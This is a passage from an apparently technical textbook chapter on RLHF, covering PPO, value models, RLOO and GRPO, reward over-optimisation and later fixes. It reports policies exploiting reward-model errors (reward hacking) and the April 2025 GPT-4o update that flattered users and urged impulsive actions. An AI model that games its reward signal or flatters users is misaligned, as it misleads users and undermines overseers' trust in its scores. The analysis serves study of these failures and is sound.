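where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. The ratio is 1 before any update. If training simply maximised $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, it could keep raising the probability of any token with a positive advantage, on the strength of one noisy estimate. PPO instead maximises

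$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

averaged over all the tokens in the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

We again treat each answer about the sky as a single action. B has an advantage of +0.5. Suppose the first few updates raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.405, a ratio of 1.35. The unclipped term is $1.35 \times 0.5 = 0.675$ and the clipped term is $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. PPO uses the smaller, 0.6. This value stays the same if B's probability rises further, so this sample no longer contributes to raising it.

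Now suppose it was A, with an advantage of −0.5, whose ratio reached 1.35. This can happen because all the answers share one network, and an update meant for another prompt can raise A's probability by accident. The two terms are −0.675 and −0.6, and the smaller is −0.675. This one does depend on the ratio, so the sample keeps pushing A back down. The full set of cases is:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect |
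|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | +0.5 | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.600 | No further push |
| 1.35 | −0.5 | −0.675 | −0.600 | −0.675 | Pushes the probability down |
| 0.70 | +0.5 | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.350 | Pushes the probability up |
| 0.70 | −0.5 | −0.350 | −0.400 | −0.400 | No further push |

Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move too far in the intended direction, but always lets PPO undo a move in the wrong direction. It is not a hard limit, because updates from other samples can still push a sample's ratio outside the range.

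Schulman and colleagues compared several versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Penalising the KL divergence from the previous policy instead averaged 0.74 at best. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, largely because of a very low score on one task. However, these policies were small networks that started from random weights, which is very different from starting with a pretrained language model.

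### Settings and details that mattered

Ziegler and colleagues used one network as both policy and value model. Stiennon and colleagues used two separate networks, because early updates to the value predictions could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. In a direct comparison, the separate networks got clearly more reward but used more memory.

A separate value model can also start as a copy of the reward model, which has already learned something about which responses score well. The reward model's outputs are less reliable for unfinished responses, because its training loss applies only at the end of a response. Huang and colleagues found that its outputs at earlier tokens were nearly always negative. In one summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end marker. The value model starts with these outputs as its predictions and must learn to improve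 them. After training, it works much like a reward model that scores every token.

The value model can be a different size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter value model for every InstructGPT policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. The 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable in training, which would have made it a worse starting point for a value model.

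Developers also have to decide whether to fix $\beta$ or adjust it during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. The later projects mostly fixed it, at 0.05 for Stiennon and colleagues and 0.02 for InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues varied it, labellers' ratings were poor at both 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. (The 2017 PPO paper also adjusts a coefficient called β, but for a penalty on distance from the previous policy.)

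Some of the details that Huang and colleagues catalogued look trivial but can ruin a run:

- **Dropout.** Many networks switch off random units during training to prevent overfitting. With PPO, the same token would then get a different probability each time the software computed it. The ratios wouldn't start at 1, and the KL penalty would be unreliable. They turned dropout off.
- **Missing end markers.** A reward model's output means little if the response has no end marker. Huang and colleagues gave every such response a fixed score of −1, as they suspect Stiennon and colleagues had done. This also discourages rambling.
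- **Padding.** Software fills short texts up to a standard length with a padding token, and many programs use the end marker for this. Supervised fine-tuning then ignores the real end markers too, so the model never learns to stop. They used a separate padding token.
- **Rescaling.** They rescaled the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation as well was optional, and it led to shorter summaries that the judge preferred less often.

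The fixed score of −1 for leaving out the end marker is a penalty only if ordinary responses score higher. One summary by a supervised model in the paper scored −3.4, so a policy that wrote many like it would have scored higher by leaving out the end marker.

Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, without searching for the best one, and repeated their runs with four random seeds. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO can therefore work without elaborate tuning, at least for short summaries. But two runs with the smallest model earned high rewards for terrible summaries, a failure discussed in the next section.

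### What InstructGPT gained

Ouyang and colleagues trained each InstructGPT policy on 256,000 responses to 31,000 different prompts, about eight per prompt. The prompts all came from customers of OpenAI's API. The researchers split each batch of 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy once on each group, so they used each response only once.

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. Some of that advantage came from GPT-3 not treating prompts as instructions to follow. When the researchers added examples of the desired behaviour to GPT-3's prompt, labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. Results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with labellers who had produced none of the training data.

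InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should only use information from the prompt, 21% of its answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, automatic graders found 69% of the largest InstructGPT model's answers and 25% of GPT-3's both true and informative.

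It was less clear that the model had become safer. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the difference disappeared. When instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

Some of the remaining mistakes probably came from the labels. The model said that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had instructed labellers to reward humility about what one knows. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The researchers thought this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises.

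### What it lost, and the pretraining mix

PPO made the model worse at several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an *alignment tax*, since developers might avoid a training method that weakens abilities they want.

Their remedy, which they called PPO-ptx, was to keep training the policy on ordinary pretraining text at the same time. It adds a term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

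where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ was 27.8. For every response in the PPO training, the model also trained on eight pretraining examples. The name InstructGPT usually refers to models trained this way.

The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
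|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The mix recovered most of the losses, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The recovery was less complete when the prompt had no examples. There, the SQuADv2 score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 with PPO and rose back to 59.9 with the mix. On DROP, most of the loss had already occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and the mix barely helped.

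A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and measured the divergence from the original GPT-3. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. This is consistent with the penalty applying only to answers to the training prompts.

Labellers liked the answers about equally with or without web text mixed into PPO training, but the mix lowered scores on TruthfulQA. At 1.3 billion parameters, plain PPO raised the share of true and informative answers from 19% to 52%, but PPO with the mix raised it only to 29%. A small model that continues training on web text may also keep more of the web's misconceptions. The drop was much smaller for the largest model, from 75% with plain PPO to 69% with the mix.

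### What PPO costs

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation policy with reinforcement learning took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days on 2020 hardware. This doesn't include the thousands of hours that labellers spent comparing summaries.

Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. That is about 12 times the 4.9 used for supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues argued that investing more in PPO training would help their customers more than building a larger model.

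### Leaving out the value model

Removing the value model is the obvious way to save memory and computation, since it needs its own training and only estimates the expected reward. A developer can estimate that more simply by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole response as one action, with a reward $R$ equal to the score minus the full KL penalty. The gradient is

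$$(R - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far in training. In the leave-one-out version, known as RLOO, the baseline for each response is the average reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these algorithms, notes that this reduces the noise and leaves the estimate correct on average.

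GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares each response with the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the response. It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping.

Suppose the policy answers the question about the sky four times, giving A, B, C and A again. Ignoring the KL penalty, the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 0.

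| Response | Reward | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| A | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Within a single group, the two methods differ only in scale, but this difference matters more across prompts. If the reward model's scores were a hundred times smaller, at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the RLOO advantages would shrink by the same factor, while the GRPO advantages would not change. GRPO can therefore learn even when the reward model barely separates the answers, a problem Razin and colleagues described in reward models. But it gives a gap of 0.01 just as much weight when the gap is only noise.

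Comparing answers within a group teaches the policy nothing when all the answers are the same, because all the advantages are then zero. At the start of training, this would happen in about 14% of groups of four. A value model that correctly predicted 0.5 would still show that four copies of A were worse than usual.

### The evidence against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data and on Anthropic's assistant data. They measured how often GPT-4 judged each policy's output better than the reference response. "Simplified PPO" here omits the ratio and clipping, and sets $\lambda$ to 1.

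| Method | Summaries (Pythia, 6.9B) | Assistant (Pythia, 6.9B) | Assistant (Llama, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Simplified PPO | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

"Back to Basics" argues that PPO is designed for problems that don't arise when fine-tuning language models. A network with random weights needs protection from large, unstable updates, but a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In the paper's experiments, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the results. Reward also rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased towards 1, so relying more on the value model's predictions lowered reward.

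I would trust these findings about PPO's parts more than the size of the gap in the table.

On the assistant data, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO. Something probably went wrong in that run, and a judge would have marked down such short replies whichever algorithm produced them. On the summarisation data, Huang and colleagues used ordinary PPO with the same 6.9-billion-parameter base model and got a win rate of nearly 80%. Their judge was GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but well-implemented PPO may be about as good as RLOO on this task.

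RLOO also had two or four responses to learn from for each prompt, so a fairer test of the value model is to compare simplified PPO, which uses one, with REINFORCE, which uses an average baseline instead. The two methods performed equally well on summaries, and REINFORCE did slightly better on the assistant data. For responses of this length, the value model's token-by-token estimates seem to add little. They could help more with longer responses, because one wrong step in a thousand-token answer is harder to find when every token gets the same advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't test that, and they used no human judges.

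### Which algorithms developers use now

Recipes published in 2025 and 2026 use either PPO or one of its replacements with learned reward models. Malik and colleagues used PPO to test reward models. Large releases are moving towards GRPO, as with Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek-V4, though DeepSeek-V4 had no conventional reward model.

GRPO removes the value model that PPO uses, but it still needs a source of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes GRPO as a method that doesn't need a learned reward model, which is true when a program checks the answers, as in much of the reasoning work that made GRPO popular. For conversation, the rewards usually come from a reward model, and the policy can exploit that model's errors under GRPO just as it can under PPO.

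The arguments for using GRPO with a reward model of human preferences are based more on its lower compute and memory use and its wide adoption than on controlled comparisons with well-tuned PPO. Most published GRPO experiments use tasks with checkable answers, where the reward is far less noisy than a prediction of human preferences.

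## Over-optimisation: when a higher score stops meaning a better answer

PPO raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Early in training, higher scores usually mean better answers. Over-optimisation is continuing to train after that stops being true. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

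Suppose answer C about the blue sky is fluent but partly wrong, and the reward model overrates it. The reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and 0.5. The table shows the best policy for each strength of the KL penalty, β.

| β | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.60 |
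| 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.53 |
| Approaching 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

As β decreases, true worth peaks at 0.60 when β is about 0.56, then falls while the score keeps rising. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell where the peak is. B is the best answer, but no value of β gives it a probability above 38%.

### Overfitting and labelling mistakes

Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted reward model predicts its training comparisons much better than new comparisons of the same kind, so a test on held-out comparisons exposes the problem. Over-optimisation can ruin a policy even when the reward model passes that test. In the example, the reward model misorders only B and C. That pair makes up a ninth of the comparisons between different answers from the starting policy, so the reward model gets 89% of them right. At the peak, the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1,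 0.3 and 0.6. That pair then makes up two-thirds of the comparisons, and the same reward model gets only 33% right.

Labellers can also be wrong. If they picked C over B because C was more polished, a reward model that scores C higher has predicted their choices correctly, and more comparisons from the same people won't help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a separate source of over-optimisation and leaves it out of its experiments. In practice the two kinds of error can look alike, since both produce high scores for bad answers.

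### Experiments with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisation policies with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, which is more than 5 nats per token because the task called for summaries under 48 tokens. That is over ten times what Ziegler and colleagues aimed for when training a model to write happy continuations. The experiment used an earlier version of the reward model, so the final version may have allowed more training before the summaries got worse.

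Over-optimisation also happens with fixed formulas such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Picking the best of many samples by ROUGE made quality peak sooner than picking by reward model score. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback.

Anthropic's researchers used a cheaper test for their 2022 assistant. They split their comparisons in half, trained separate reward models on each half, and trained policies against the first half's models. They then scored those policies with the second half's models. The two sets of scores agreed early in training, but later the second set was lower. Larger reward models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because reward models trained on the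 same workers' choices can share mistakes.

### Why the score follows the square root of the divergence

The square-root relation mentioned earlier comes from these experiments. Doubling the gain in score took about four times the divergence.

The researchers explained this by considering a small change to the policy, of size $\delta$. The starting policy had not been trained for reward, so it isn't at a peak, and a small change raises the score in proportion to $\delta$. The divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. The increase in score is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

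They inferred that the policy stayed close to its starting point for most of the training. They also conjectured that the straight line might mark where training only brings out behaviour the model already had, rather than teaching it something new. The relation concerns the reward model's own scores, so none of this implies that the answers improve at the same rate.

### A reward model in place of people

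Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality, calling it the "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they trained policies on the proxy scores alone and tracked how the gold score changed throughout.

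They compared PPO with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy as it is, draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. In the running example, the average true worth rises from 0.35 with one sample to 0.72 with six, then falls to 0.50 with 64, because C almost always turns up among 64 samples. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

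when no two answers have the same score. This gives 0.64 nats for four samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ by method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The $\alpha$ term is a gain proportional to $d$, and the $\beta$ term is the loss from over-optimisation.

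With made-up constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when $d$ is 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats) and falls to zero when $d$ is 4 (16 nats). For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at about 1.8 at 20 nats and falls to zero at about 148 nats. In general, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at the peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

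Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also fit new data up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data gave an improvement that making four passes over the same data did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

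PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Two kinds of error help explain the shape of these curves. In the first, each proxy score is the answer's true quality plus independent random noise, so choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for noise that raised the score. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Gao and colleagues show that this kind of error makes true gains smaller than the gains in proxy score but never makes true quality fall.

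They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

The gold model in this experiment produced labels with no random disagreement and belonged to the same family as the proxies. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They didn't think their 2022 models could do this.

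### How far the data can support training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much training a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true worths of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

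where $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many normal draws beats the average by an amount that grows very slowly with the number of draws. The logarithm is 6.4 when $pM$ is 300 and 11.0 when it is 30,000, so a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only 31%. The advice for developers is to let the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because stopping earlier wastes data and going further risks over-optimisation.

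They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$.

The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% in the same test and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, but it did worse with the larger proxies. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. They trained no policies with reinforcement learning and used no human labels.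 Their formula describes how high the peak can be, while Gao and colleagues' formulas also describe the fall after it.

### Whether the KL penalty prevents it

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. At a given divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would have. They therefore used no penalty in their other experiments, though they had seen signs that this result was sensitive to the training settings.

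The running example has the same weakness. The penalty limits how much probability C can gain, but it would limit a good answer with the same score and starting probability just as much. It works better against gibberish, because the reference model almost never writes it. The penalty is also useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training, if it makes the policy settle at a safe distance from the reference model.

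### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue that keeping the KL divergence from the reference model low can fail to prevent over-optimisation. They treat the score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Their main assumption is that the errors make the score *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, these policies are hardly better than the reference model.

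A policy can raise the average score by about 10 or more by copying the reference model except on answers whose error is above a threshold $t$, which it gives with a total probability of $10/t$. In the table, the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability of the extreme answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
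|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | 18.4 nats |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can raise its average score with the least KL penalty by very rarely giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Users would notice almost no change, good or bad.

The weakest premise is the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that scores on ordinary text looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by over 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. They didn't search every possible text, so worse cases may exist.

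The proof also shows only that such policies exist. PPO may not find them, because it can't reinforce an answer that never appears among its samples. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, and might really improve the answers. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence to a fixed target.

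They also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true worth, and true worth has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true worth without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw true worth fall, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the quality of the answer, which can cause over-optimisation even without heavy tails. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then mostly go to middling answers that were overrated by chance, although the errors average zero at every level of quality.

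A developer can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which weighs large increases in probability more heavily. Giving a worse answer more rarely then raises the penalty instead of lowering it, as the last column of the table shows. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the average score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Best-of-n sampling is also less exposed to this problem, because it can only return an answer that appears among the $n$ samples.

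In their experiments, the score from a stronger reward model rose at first under every penalty, then collapsed under the KL penalty but levelled off under the Rényi penalties. They created the heavy tails by raising the training scores to powers of 6 to 10. They also used the same coefficient for all the penalties, and Rényi divergence of a higher order is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) lists guarantees for the KL penalty under heavy-tailed errors as future work.

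### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Other remedies change the score. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far the reward model's average error can grow as the policy moves. It is the typical error on the training data, multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{train}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]}$$

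where $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the policy that wrote the training answers and the prompts are the same in both cases. In the running example, the only error is C's extra 1.5 points, and the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers is 0.47. If the policy always gives C, the multiplier is 3.16 and the limit is 1.5, exactly the error that occurs. New comparisons from the improved policy would reduce this mismatch, as the next section discusses.

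An ensemble of reward models that differ in their training data or random starting point can reveal some of these errors without new labels. Developers treat disagreement between the models as a warning. Suppose three models agree on A and B but score C at 2, 0.6 and 0.4. Their average for C is 1, the same as for B. A pessimistic rule uses the lowest score for C, 0.4, and ranks B first.

Taking the lowest score guards against uncertainty in the reward models, whereas the pessimistic scores of Siththaranjan and colleagues guarded against disagreement between people. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not eliminate it. If all three reward models learned from the same labellers to overrate polished answers, they will all score C at 2, and taking the lowest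 score won't help. Pessimistic scoring can also penalise a good answer just because it is unlike the training examples.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

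The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. Training favours the honest reply until user ratings make up a third of the total weight, and the flattering reply beyond that.

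OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the sycophantic update. Results on its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to showing that those ratings were the problem.

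This failure differed somewhat from the one Gao and colleagues measured. Users may have liked the replies when they rated them. If so, the reward predicted their reactions correctly, and the mistake was to treat those reactions as a measure of quality. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed.

### Flattery in preference data

People do somewhat favour flattery when they compare answers. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including Anthropic's, and considered whether agreement was justified. Preferred answers were somewhat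 more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often when the user deserved agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such a bias worse. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the reference model's replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for the agreeing replies. With a strong penalty, the group with the higher average score becomes more common. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can determine which group does.

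Suppose that before training, 30% of replies agree with the user and the other 70% correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and one in ten scores 4, so they average 0.4. Training with $\beta = 4$ lowers the share of agreeing replies to 28%, but training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 50%. A developer who tested only the lighter training, with $\beta = 4$, would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

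If the reference model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little sycophancy to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement and that this preference shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

However, much of the sycophancy may already be there before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came later, with OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users'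 opinions rising from 82% to 94% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

These models learned from preferences through direct methods, which can also over-optimise but don't use a separate reward model or PPO. The results therefore weaken the general claim that preference training causes sycophancy, but don't test the pipeline described here. Supervised examples written by older chatbots could also pass on flattery those chatbots had learned from human preferences. Yang and colleagues recommend filtering for sycophancy at every stage, starting with the pretraining data.

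## Offline, batched and online collection of comparisons

A reward model learns from comparisons of responses that a policy wrote at one point in its training. The policy then changes, and the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. Developers can collect new comparisons to keep up, on one of three schedules:

| Schedule | When people compare responses | Whose responses they compare | Reward model while the policy trains |
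|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, before policy training | The starting policy's | Fixed |
| Batched | In rounds, between training runs | Mostly recent policies' | Fixed within each round |
| Online | Throughout policy training | The current policy's | Retrained repeatedly |

Papers use these names inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues called their work "offline", although they alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week and called this "iterated online" training, while noting that this wasn't the usual meaning of "online". By the table's definitions, both projects collected comparisons in batches.

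"Online" also has a meaning that doesn't involve people. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for training in which the policy learns from responses it has recently generated, even if a fixed reward model judges all of them. By that definition, InstructGPT's PPO stage was online, though labellers took no part in it.

### How a reward model goes out of date

The untrained policy gives answers A, B and C about the blue sky with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labellers judge 1,000 pairs of independent samples, only about 60 of those pairs are B against C. Training with β = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so B and C make up 72% of the policy's answers, but the reward model was trained on few direct comparisons of the two.

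Suppose labellers choose C over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true score gap of 1. An estimate of this gap from 60 comparisons would typically be off by about 0.29. A second batch of 1,000 pairs, sampled from the trained policy, would contain about 260 comparisons of B and C, and those alone would reduce the typical error to 0.14.

New comparisons fix only the errors that come from having too little relevant data, not the mistakes that labellers share.

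### A label quota that grows during training

Ziegler and colleagues built a fully online system in 2019. PPO trained on 2 million sampled responses, and a formula set how many labels the team needed before PPO could go on to response number $n$:

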